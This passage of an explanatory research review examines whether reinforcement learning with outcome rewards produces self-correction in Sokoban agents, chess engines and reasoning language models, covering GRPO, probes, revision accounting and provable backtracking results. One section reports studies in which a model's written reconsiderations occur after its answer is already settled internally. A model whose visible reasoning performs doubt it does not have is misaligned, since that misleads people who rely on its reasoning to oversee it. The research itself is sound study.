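# Does reinforcement learning produce self-correction in any architecture?

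## Background: three kinds of system and one claim

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and has its parameters updated to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Programs trained this way play chess and Go above human level, solve box-pushing puzzles and work through competition mathematics. Some also appear to settle on a plan, meet evidence that it will fail, and switch to another. Self-correction, in the broad sense, means dropping or changing a provisional plan, step or answer because of evidence that it was wrong. Plan revision is the narrower case in which a system changes an intended course of action before carrying it out, whether or not it writes anything down.

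*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient starting point for the idea that the reward itself produces self-correction. It examines the inside of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push may make the level unsolvable. The paper reports that the agent learned to "evaluate and revise plans". In the same passage, it compares this to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the model breaks off a solution, writes something like "wait" and goes back over its steps.

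The two systems have little in common apart from their training signal. One is a small network that sees an 8-by-8 grid and has never processed text, while the other has 671 billion parameters and produces only text. Both were rewarded for progress on the task, with no explicit reward for revising, and both seem to have learned the same habit of self-correction. This suggests that the training signal may be the cause. A more general claim is that rewarding a system for success will produce self-correction in any architecture. Bush and colleagues do not make that claim. They write about what agents can learn, and they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan at all.

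### How a reward changes behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or state. In Sokoban, the state is the board and the actions are the four moves and standing still. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward comes from a check on the finished text. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a solved puzzle or a correct answer, so it doesn't show which of several thousand steps contributed to that result.

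Policy-gradient methods turn such a score into a change of parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the classic version, REINFORCE, into a step size, a reward measured against a baseline, and a term for the action taken:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, and $b(s_t)$ is the baseline, often an estimate of what the policy would normally collect from that state. The advantage is $G_t - b(s_t)$. The action $a_t$ becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The formula has no separate term for the quality of the reasoning behind an action, so a useless "wait" in a successful solution is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.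 The effects of useless steps tend to average out only over many samples.

The Sokoban agent gets its baseline from a second output of its own network, which learns to predict future reward. DeepSeek used a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no such predictor. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

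$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the question then contributes no gradient, apart from a penalty term that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. An outcome reward can strengthen a behaviour only after that behaviour has appeared in a sample.

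### Three kinds of system

Researchers classify reinforcement-learning agents by what their designers built in. A model-based agent has a component that predicts how the world will respond to an action, and usually a search procedure that uses those predictions to try out moves before making one. A model-free agent has no such separate component and maps states directly to actions. In Bush and colleagues' classification, the game-playing program AlphaZero has the rules of its game and a handwritten search, its successor MuZero learns its model but keeps the handwritten search, and the Sokoban agent has neither a built-in model nor a handwritten search. A model-free network may still develop look-ahead in its weights, meaning that it uses information about future moves to choose the present one.

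The Sokoban agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state forward over time. An ordinary recurrent network updates that state once per move, but the DRC runs its three layers three times before each move, which lets it compute more before acting. Each pass is called a tick. Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 levels for 250 million moves. The reward was −0.01 per step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Training started from random weights and used no demonstrations or human play.

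Chess engines of the AlphaZero type also start with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a program that begins with random play and trains a neural network to estimate move probabilities and position values, using only games against itself. Engineers supplied the program's Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines of play from the current position and shifts its effort away from a line once the opponent's replies make it look bad. The search picks the moves in the self-play games, and the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner. The training signal ultimately comes from the results of games, but much of it reaches the network through a search that already switches between plans. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the same design mastered Go, chess and shogi,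 but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Much of the research on what such networks learn concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained on the AlphaZero pattern. Its network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in which each part of the input can draw information from every other part through a mechanism called attention. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that this network still plays strongly when the engine's search is switched off and the network chooses each move in a single pass. "Leela changed its mind" can therefore mean that the search changed the engine's choice of move, or that something the network learned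 changed the choice without any search.

Reasoning language models, by contrast, start with pretraining, which teaches a transformer to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly human text. Many developers add mid-training, a late stage on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) observes that the term has no standard definition, but developers usually raise the share of science, code and reasoning text and lower the learning rate, as *ReMiT* (2026) summarises. The result is the base model. Developers have generally fine-tuned it on worked solutions before any reinforcement learning, but zero-RL applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

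DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of zero-RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes training for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each. In mathematics, a response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if not. A separate format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. The report also describes the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These included a great deal of mathematics and code and, by the company's account, a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the crawled pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Of the three kinds of system, only this one starts from human text, which contains many examples of people changing their minds.

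DeepSeek-R1, the model that Bush and colleagues name, is even further than R1-Zero from a test of reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on reasoning text that human annotators had cleaned up, then applied reinforcement learning. It then started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. For the first stage, DeepSeek preferred examples that contained reflection and verification, and it warns in its report that the vivid reasoning style mostly reflects the company's engineering. An "aha" from R1 is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning can produce by itself, so the comparison with Sokoban has to rest on R1-Zero.

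Newer systems combine these ingredients more thoroughly. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a pretrained model that handles both text and images and plays Sokoban and other games by generating pictures of what its moves would lead to. Its developers first fine-tuned it on demonstrations, some of which compare two complete plans, and then applied GRPO with a reward for success or failure. After that second stage, Agima imagined one plan and looked for another only if it predicted that the first would fail. The reward plainly shaped this plan revision, but the model had already been pretrained and shown how to compare plans.

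### Telling the causes apart

An ablation removes or disables one ingredient and measures what changes. The Agima developers ran one on their model before its reinforcement learning, letting it see the real board only every five moves. The model solved 40% of four-box Sokoban puzzles with its own imagined pictures, 1% when these were replaced with blank grey images, and 43% when they were replaced with pictures of the true outcomes. So the model was using the content of the pictures, and the extra steps of computation alone did not help. Ablations can also remove an ingredient of training, such as a kind of pretraining text or the reward.

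When a network doesn't write out its reasoning, researchers have to read its internal activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract information from them. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw board for comparison, since a probe that does no better on the activations has found nothing that the network itself computed. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the agent uses it, they used activation interventions, which involve changing the activations and observing the agent's behaviour. For example, they took the vector $w_k$ that a probe associates with "a box will leave this square to the right", added it to the activations $g$ at that square to get $g' = g + w_k$, and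 checked whether the agent then pushed the box that way.

### What the claim needs

Four things must hold before the resemblance between the systems supports a general claim about reward:

1. The systems do the same kind of thing when they revise.
2. Revising raises the reward that a system can expect.
3. Training can reach the behaviour from where the system starts.
4. The reward accounts for the behaviour, and not the architecture, a built-in search or earlier data.

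None of these assumptions is safe. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) distinguish thinking in the DRC agent, which is computation inside the policy, from thinking in R1, which is an action the policy selects, since writing "wait" is a choice of token like any other. A chess engine's search runs outside the network altogether. Hanna and Corrado also give a reason to doubt that revising always helps. In their formal model, a fully optimal policy never pauses to think, because thinking brings no reward itself and delays the reward from acting, so any benefit has to come from the policy's imperfections.

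Whether reinforcement learning can produce a behaviour depends heavily on the prior, meaning what the model already does, and how often, before training. Clay and colleagues tested this with a deliberately trivial behaviour, producing a particular film quotation, and an all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never did afterwards. On a single competition problem that another model solved 4% of the time, an all-or-nothing reward raised success to 10%, while a reward that gave partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. This difference matters for the Sokoban comparison, because an agent that earns a point for each box it places is getting partial credit, while R1-Zero's accuracy reward in mathematics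 was all-or-nothing.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise, and the wording of the original reports does not settle it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the journal version of the DeepSeek paper, says that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during training. A few lines earlier, it says that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Both statements can be true, and they leave open how much of the reflection was new.

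The claim that reinforcement learning produces self-correction has three readings. The first is that reinforcement learning is sufficient, meaning that any capable network will learn to revise if it is rewarded on tasks where revising helps. One network that trains well on such tasks and never revises would count against this. The second is that reinforcement learning is necessary, which a single system that learned to revise in some other way would refute. The third is only that reinforcement learning amplifies self-correction, making it more frequent in a system that already shows some. Amplification can be real even if both stronger readings are false, but establishing it requires measuring the behaviour before training as well as after. Someone who saw only the end of Clay and colleagues' experiment, when Qwen2-7B recited its quotation 99.9% of the time, could easily and wrongly conclude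 that the reward had taught it the line.

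## What counts as self-correction

Anyone who wants to measure self-correction before and after training has to decide what to count. In the systems described so far, at least five behaviours look like a change of mind:

- Plan revision in hidden activations: a network's internal representation of what it will do changes before it acts.
- Backtracking by a hand-written search: code that engineers wrote returns to an earlier position and tries another move.
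- Recovery after an executed mistake: an agent has already made a bad move and finds a way to succeed from there.
- A written revision marker: a language model announces a reconsideration with a word such as "wait" or "actually".
- A changed answer on a second attempt: a model gives a complete answer, goes over the question again and gives a different one.

The general claim about reward depends on these behaviours being of the same kind. If they are not, finding one in a Sokoban agent and another in R1-Zero is weak evidence of a common cause.

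### Detecting, abandoning and replacing

Full self-correction means detecting that the current choice is wrong, abandoning it, and finding a better one. For example, a Sokoban agent that plans to push a box down a dead-end corridor has to detect the dead end, drop the route, and find another that works. An agent could also complete only some of these steps, by detecting the problem but pushing the box anyway, or by switching to a route that is just as bad.

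Language models can detect and correct errors at very different rates. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, asking them to judge each solution in one test and to check and correct it in another. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and fixed 43. As Li suggests, a model that fixes more errors than it recognises is probably solving the problem afresh. GPT-3.5's high detection score is hard to interpret because Li ran the detection test only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

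Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, avoid that problem by comparing how often a model revises its wrong answers with how often it revises its right ones. On a four-choice mathematics test, five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors. The researchers then told each model when its answer was wrong, but not which answer was right. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would succeed 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4% and Llama 3.1 405B scored only 16.8%. Llama must often have kept its answer or switched to an especially tempting wrong one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck, but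 the newer results suggest that the bottleneck depends on the model and the task.

The definition also requires evidence that the first choice was wrong. The results of further computation have to count as such evidence, because a real network has not already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent stand still for five steps, and its plan became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks although the board stayed the same. Tao and colleagues argue that a model gets no evidence of error from rereading its own answer, and that it cannot become less uncertain about the truth without outside information. They contrast this with formal theories of belief revision, in which new information that conflicts with existing beliefs triggers the change. Their argument works for an ideal reasoner, which has already drawn every conclusion, but not for a real network.

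### Revision in activations, in a search and in action

The probes and interventions that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent can show that a network forms a plan and acts on it. For one set of interventions, they built 200 levels in which the agent could push a box along a short or a long route. Adding the probe's vectors for the long route to the third layer made the agent take that route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for vectors from random probes.

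It is harder to show that the agent drops a plan because the plan is bad. The evidence is examples in which the probe first reads out an obvious but unworkable route and then a longer one that works. But a plan can also become more accurate when the agent fills in missing pieces without abandoning anything, and the average improvement over the 15 extra ticks fits either explanation. To distinguish them, we would need to count the cases in which one complete route replaces another and check that the agent keeps the first route when it would have worked.

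In a chess engine, the search's visit counts and estimated values record any change in which move it prefers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that Leela's search gives more visits to moves that the network favours or that lead to better predicted outcomes, and that the engine plays the most visited move. Suppose a capture has received 300 of the first 400 visits when the search finds a reply that wins the queen. The capture's estimated value falls, later visits go to other moves, and after 1,000 visits another move has the most. A return to the starting position does not by itself count as self-correction, because the search goes back there after every line, good or bad. The search also routinely samples neglected moves, so a visit to a second move does not mean that the first has failed.

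Recovery is different because the mistake has already changed the environment. To test for it, researchers let agents continue from a state just after an error. *PivotOPD* (2026), for instance, replays 72 decisive mistakes in a simulated household, eight times for each agent. Every agent starts from the same bad position because an agent can also finish more tasks by making fewer mistakes, without being better at recovering from them. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a standard reinforcement-learning method reduced the errors of the model Qwen3-8B but left its recovery rates largely unchanged.

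Other training has improved recovery from mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that after an injected wrong move in a grid game, a trained agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for its base model. From ordinary states, the trained agent chose the better action in only 42.8% of cases, so a general improvement in single moves does not explain its advantage.

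*Lost in Recovery* (2026) distinguishes implicit recovery, in which a computer-using agent keeps acting from the error state, from explicit recovery, in which a separate policy tries to restore an earlier state. Movements that look like recovery can also occur when nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), robots that learned from human corrections given after an error often made such movements during good runs, so they had learned how to make a correction but not when one was needed.

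Even when an agent really recovers from an error, it may still fail the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs in which language-model agents had made errors. The agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. These are correlations, and easier tasks may allow both more recovery and more success, but they are a reason not to count every repaired error as progress.

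### Written markers and the people or models that count them

Revision markers are the easiest of the five to find, because a program can search for the words, but papers search for different words. *ReflCtrl* (2025) labels a step as reflective if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) excludes "wait" and "try again" because they often give false positives, and searches for expressions such as "recheck" and "think again". Two studies could therefore report very different amounts of reflection in the same text.

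Even a strict list of phrases can miscount self-correction. In one example from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a model looks for a multiple of 23 by trying values of $k$ in turn, and writes that if a value fails, it will "increase k and check again". The phrase "check again" is on the list, but the model is describing the next step of its procedure, not correcting an error. Vocabulary also varies between model families. Qwen2.5 models often write "check again", while Llama models more often write "think again", so a list that suits one family may undercount self-correction in another. A model may also revise without using any of these expressions. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a replication of R1-style training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "wait, that's an aha moment" tone.

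A language model acting as judge can catch unmarked revisions, but it also makes errors. When asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4, one model considered 496, noted that it is not divisible by 3, and moved on to 492. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, called this self-reflection, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* counts as a false positive. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the model rejected 496 for a good reason but had only been testing it and had never settled on it. Unless the judge's instructions distinguish testing a candidate from revising an answer, ordinary trial and error will look like self-correction.

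In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a judge and a human expert gave the same label to 88.7% of 1,000 reflection steps. But both read only the text, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model had already settled on its answer internally.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for that internal answer in DeepSeek-R1. They trained probes to predict the model's final choice on multiple-choice questions from its activations partway through the reasoning. As a second check, they interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final choice throughout 215 of 522 responses. In those responses, 2.0% of the steps still contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the others.

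According to the paper's abstract, written reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief, but a twofold difference does not support a claim that strong. Harder questions might also produce both more doubt and more written reconsiderations without one causing the other. The timing is also inconclusive. On MMLU, R1's written reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this pattern disappeared on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the written change tended to come before the internal one. Written reconsiderations can accompany real changes of answer, but they are not a reliable measure of them.

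### Second answers and the accounting formula

A grader can tell that an answer changed by comparing the first attempt with the second, but the change isn't always self-correction. It is often confused with resampling, in which a model answers the question again from scratch and sometimes reaches a different answer by luck. Tao and colleagues found that revision was not significantly better than fresh attempts on their mathematics test for any of the five models, and was slightly worse for one.

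Grading can also make a model appear to correct itself. If a model runs out of space before stating its answer, the grader marks it wrong, and a readable second attempt then looks like a correction. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated these cases from those in which both answers were readable. In five tests of two large models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, they found apparent gains of up to 27.5 percentage points, but none of the net gain came from pairs in which both answers were readable. With other models, they forced a readable answer from the reasoning already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect among readable pairs.

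Once the answers are readable, a net gain or loss combines two opposite flows. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = f(1-A) - bA$$

so revision helps only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{A}{1-A}.$$

Suppose a model corrects a fraction $f = 0.20$ of its wrong answers and breaks a fraction $b = 0.10$ of its right ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains $0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.08$ and loses $0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.06$, so it rises to 62%. A model with the same rates that starts at 90% gains 0.02 and loses 0.09, so it falls to 83%, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. Gains and losses balance at an accuracy of $f/(f+b)$, or about 67% here. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives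 the same expression as the level that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds. If the two rates stayed constant and were the same for every question, the model that began at 90% would keep falling towards 67%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the formula holds exactly for any set of paired answers. It does not explain why a model changes an answer, and the rates may differ on other questions or with another prompt. Reitich also shows that the same net result can come from very different numbers of corrected and newly wrong answers. In one published test, GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. It might have fixed none of its nine errors and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or fixed all nine and changed 17.

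*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how the change in accuracy after revision depends on initial accuracy. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers had been right. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama 3.1 70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers had been right. A rise in accuracy after revision is therefore a poor measure of how well a model revises, and comparisons before and after reinforcement learning need both the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of right answers broken.

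### Hard cases

Recovery from a mistake counts as self-correction only if the agent had a plan or choice and changed it. A thermostat that turns on the heating in a cold room is not correcting itself, because the error is in the room and the thermostat has no earlier decision to abandon. Some agents' recoveries may be no different. An agent without memory that picks a good move for whatever board it sees will often recover from a mistake, but it would do the same if someone else had set up that board.

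A network that only grows more confident in one answer does not qualify either. If the same chess move has a probability of 40% in an early layer, 60% in a later one and 90% at the output, the network has not dropped an earlier choice. Leela's network behaves differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out the move that each layer would favour, and in one puzzle the favourite changes from a capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning knight sacrifice. Judged by this method, the network abandoned several candidates, but a new favourite in a later layer does not show that the network detected a fault in the old one.

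A tree search never rejects a move for good, but it always has a provisional choice. This is the move with the most visits, which the engine would play if it had to move immediately. The engine abandons that choice, and so corrects itself, when bad results for the move let another overtake it. Spreading the search more widely without changing the most-visited move doesn't count as self-correction.

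A model that writes "wait", checks its work and repeats the same answer has not corrected that answer, though the check may have been useful. *Self-Verification Dilemma* separates such confirmatory rechecks from corrective ones. The model may still have corrected a step along the way, such as an arithmetic slip that did not affect the result. Any count of self-corrections should therefore specify whether it covers steps or final answers.

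A change from right to wrong can still be an attempt at self-correction, because misleading evidence can give a model an apparent reason to abandon its answer. For example, a faulty check may lead it to drop a correct answer. The formula counts such failed attempts under $b$. In some puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network favours the winning move, but the final output replaces it with a worse one. In 97.0% of the puzzles that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* collected, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move. In those puzzles the change went against the network's own evaluation, so it does not resemble even a failed self-correction.

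### What each kind of system can show

The first premise holds only at a very general level. All these systems can make a provisional choice, encounter evidence against it and replace it, but they do so in different places, and evidence of one behaviour does not establish another. The table shows what each kind of system could do in principle, whether or not anyone has observed it.

| Behaviour | Recurrent Sokoban agent | Chess network without search | Chess engine with search | Reasoning language model |
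|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan revision in hidden activations | Yes, over ticks and moves | Yes, over the layers of one pass | Yes, inside its network | Yes, over layers and tokens |
| Backtracking by a hand-written search | No | No | Yes | Only if engineers add a search around it |
| Recovery after an executed mistake | Yes, unless the push was irreversible | Yes, in later moves | Yes, in later moves | Yes, when it acts in a game or through tools |
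| Written revision marker | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changed answer on a second attempt | Only if an experimenter presents the same board again with more ticks | No, the same position gives the same output | Yes, after a longer search | Yes |

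## When a reward for the final outcome makes revision pay

Training with an outcome reward will teach a system to revise only if revising gets more reward than not revising and training can reach that behaviour from the system's starting point. These are the second and third premises of the general claim. Small artificial tasks are good for testing them because researchers can calculate how revision changes the reward and sometimes prove what training will produce.

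### What turning back is worth

An agent starts at the root of a tree-shaped maze and searches for a hidden goal. Every junction has three branches, and the goal is equally likely to be at any of the end points. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In a maze one level deep, an agent that never turns back succeeds with probability 1/3. In a maze two levels deep, it has to guess right twice, so the probability is 1/9. Depth-first search follows a branch to its end, returns to the most recent junction with an untried branch, and takes that branch next. It always reaches the goal but takes more moves, averaging 3 instead of 1 in the shallower maze and 12 instead of 2 in the deeper one.

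This advantage depends on four conditions:

- Errors can be detected. If a dead end looks just like a junction, the agent doesn't know when to turn back.
- Choices can be undone. If every door locks behind the agent, its chance in the shallower maze stays at 1/3. Some pushes in Sokoban are irreversible in the same way.
- Computation is left over. With a limit of one move in the shallower maze, turning back is worthless. A limit of three moves raises success to 2/3, and only five moves make it certain.
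- Getting it right first time is not easier to learn. If a sign at the root always pointed to the goal, an agent that learned to read it would never need to turn back.

Hanna and Corrado's fully optimal policy, which never pauses to think, is an extreme case of the last condition failing. Language models can usually detect their errors to some degree, and the accounting formula gives the point at which revising breaks even. In *PAG* (2025), a model learns to check its own answer and to revise only when it judges the answer wrong. When the developers made it revise every time, the share of answers it changed fell rapidly during training. The check can also fail, as in another variant where the model ended up judging every answer to be wrong.

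### A transformer that learns to backtrack

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a small transformer can learn depth-first search in such mazes from an outcome reward alone. Their mazes are k-ary trees, in which every junction has $k$ branches. At each step the agent receives only the identity of its current position, or node, and a label that marks the node as a junction, a failed leaf or the goal. It then goes down one of the $k$ branches or takes the action "up", which returns it to the junction above. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An illegal move, such as repeating an action already tried at the same node, ends the episode with no reward.

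The network has two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up information from earlier in the input. One head retrieves the branches that the agent has already tried at its current node. The other retrieves the labels, which is how the network detects failure. The network converts both results into a probability for each action:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid \text{history}) = \text{softmax}\big(P\,h_1 + Q\,h_2\big)$$

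Here $h_1$ is the output of the head that records which branches have been tried, and $h_2$ is the output of the head that detects failure. The learned matrices $P$ and $Q$ turn these outputs into a score for each action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so actions with higher scores are more probable.

Some invented numbers show how the two heads' scores combine when $k = 3$. Suppose that at a junction, the label head gives each branch a score of 2 and "up" a score of −6, so the agent goes down. At a failed leaf, it gives "up" the highest score instead. The other head divides a total penalty of 60 evenly among the branches already tried at that junction. After one failure, that branch scores 2 − 60 = −58 and the agent picks one of the other two. After three failures, each branch scores 2 − 20 = −18, which is below −6, so the agent goes up. A total penalty of 15 would also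 steer the agent away from one or two failed branches, but after three failures each branch would score 2 − 5 = −3, and the agent would go up only about 2% of the time.

Every parameter starts at zero, so with three branches the agent initially picks each of the four actions with probability 1/4. On a one-level tree, this random policy succeeds in about 28% of episodes, and about 12% of those successes include going up from a failed leaf, which is enough for a policy gradient to learn from. At the first failed leaf, going up leads to the goal about 27% of the time, while every other action ends the episode without reward. The average success rate over the four actions is about 7%, so "up" has an advantage of about +0.20 and each of the others about −0.07.

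In the proof, the agent first learns to go up at failed leaves and down at the root, but does not yet distinguish tried branches from untried ones. The penalty on tried branches then grows, and the agent stops retrying them.

An agent cannot learn the whole search from one-level trees. It always finds the goal before it runs out of branches at the root, so it never has to give up on a junction. The penalty therefore stays too small, like the 15 in the invented example. Yang and colleagues proved that after this stage of training, success on a tree with $l$ levels is at most proportional to $1/k^{l-1}$. With three branches ($k = 3$), that suggests roughly 1/3 at two levels and 1/9 at three.

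The second stage of training therefore used two-level trees and updated only the matrix that sets the penalty. The agent then learned to leave a junction whose branches had all failed. After this stage, its success rate can be brought as close to 100% as desired on trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum, including uneven ones, although it never trained on trees with more than two levels.

The proof assumes that $k$ is large, so the experiments with $k = 3$ are a useful check on smaller trees. Yang and colleagues trained an agent for 1,000 iterations on one-level trees and 49,600 on two-level trees, then tested it on random trees up to four levels deep. The results broadly agreed with the theory. In a second experiment, some branches were more likely than others to lead to the goal, and later rewards counted for less. The agent learned to try the more likely branches first, so the reward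 shaped the order of the search as well as the backtracking.

This is strong evidence that an outcome reward can turn random moves into systematic backtracking, but the set-up provides much of what is hard to obtain in other tasks. "Up" is a built-in action that returns the agent to the previous junction, and a label marks every failure. Repeating a failed action ends the episode, which is a severe penalty. The set-up also restricts one head to comparing nodes and the other to comparing labels, so their different roles are partly built in. And because the goal's position is random and hidden, no policy can learn to find it on the first try. The task therefore meets all four conditions by design. The theorem explains how a network can learn when to go back, provided it already has a way to do so and a signal that it has failed.

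### What training can reach

An agent that samples "up" one time in four will find backtracking quickly. Of eight such agents at a failed leaf, two on average will go up, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. If a language model could backtrack only by writing a text pattern with a probability of one in a million per answer, the pattern would appear about once in 125,000 groups of eight answers to the same question. R1-Zero's entire training run produced about 5.3 million answers, so the pattern would appear about five times if its probability stayed the same, and those answers might not be good enough to be reinforced.

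A behaviour that never appears in a sample never earns a reward, which is why Qwen3-8B never learned its film quotation. A complex behaviour does not have to appear whole, but training has to sample its parts, and those parts have to combine. Yang and colleagues' agent was never trained on a four-level tree but could search one, because leaving a failed leaf and leaving an exhausted junction are the only steps needed to search a tree of any depth.

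*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies a model that can already move backwards after pretraining. In its task, a fork leads to $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ stages with $L$ parallel routes through each stage. Pretraining teaches the model which moves are possible and makes them equally likely, so it wanders in both directions.

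Wei and Kim compared two ways of training this model further. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct paths makes it move forward reliably but doesn't change what it does after a dead end, because those paths contain no dead ends. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target minus a penalty for path length, makes it move forward reliably and also return reliably to the fork after a dead end.

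The model trained by reinforcement learning needs a number of search steps proportional to $WK$, while the fine-tuned model needs a number proportional to $WL^K$. If $L = 5$, each time the fine-tuned model has gone back through a stage, it has only a one-in-six chance of retreating further. Otherwise it goes all the way back to the dead end. In an experiment with $W = K = 15$ and $L = 5$, reinforcement learning reduced the average search to 900 steps, whereas the factor $L^K$ in the fine-tuned model's search time is about 30 billion.

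Here reinforcement learning amplifies a backward movement that the model already had, and makes it selective. Early in training, though, the gradient may push the model away from retreating in the middle of a branch, because a model that faces backwards there may have turned round by accident instead of returning from a dead end. As accidental turns become rarer, retreating starts to increase the expected reward throughout the branch. As in the tree task, the model cannot learn to choose correctly first time, because it cannot see which target it has to reach. Wei and Kim also proved that fine-tuning on the search traces of the model trained by reinforcement learning teaches efficient backtracking, so even in this task a model can learn it by imitation.

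The mix of training problems also affects what a model can learn. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) studies a task in which the input describes two separate chains of $n$ points and names a starting point. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if it ends on the chain where it started. At first, it is slightly more likely to go forward, but it sometimes goes backward or jumps to the other chain.

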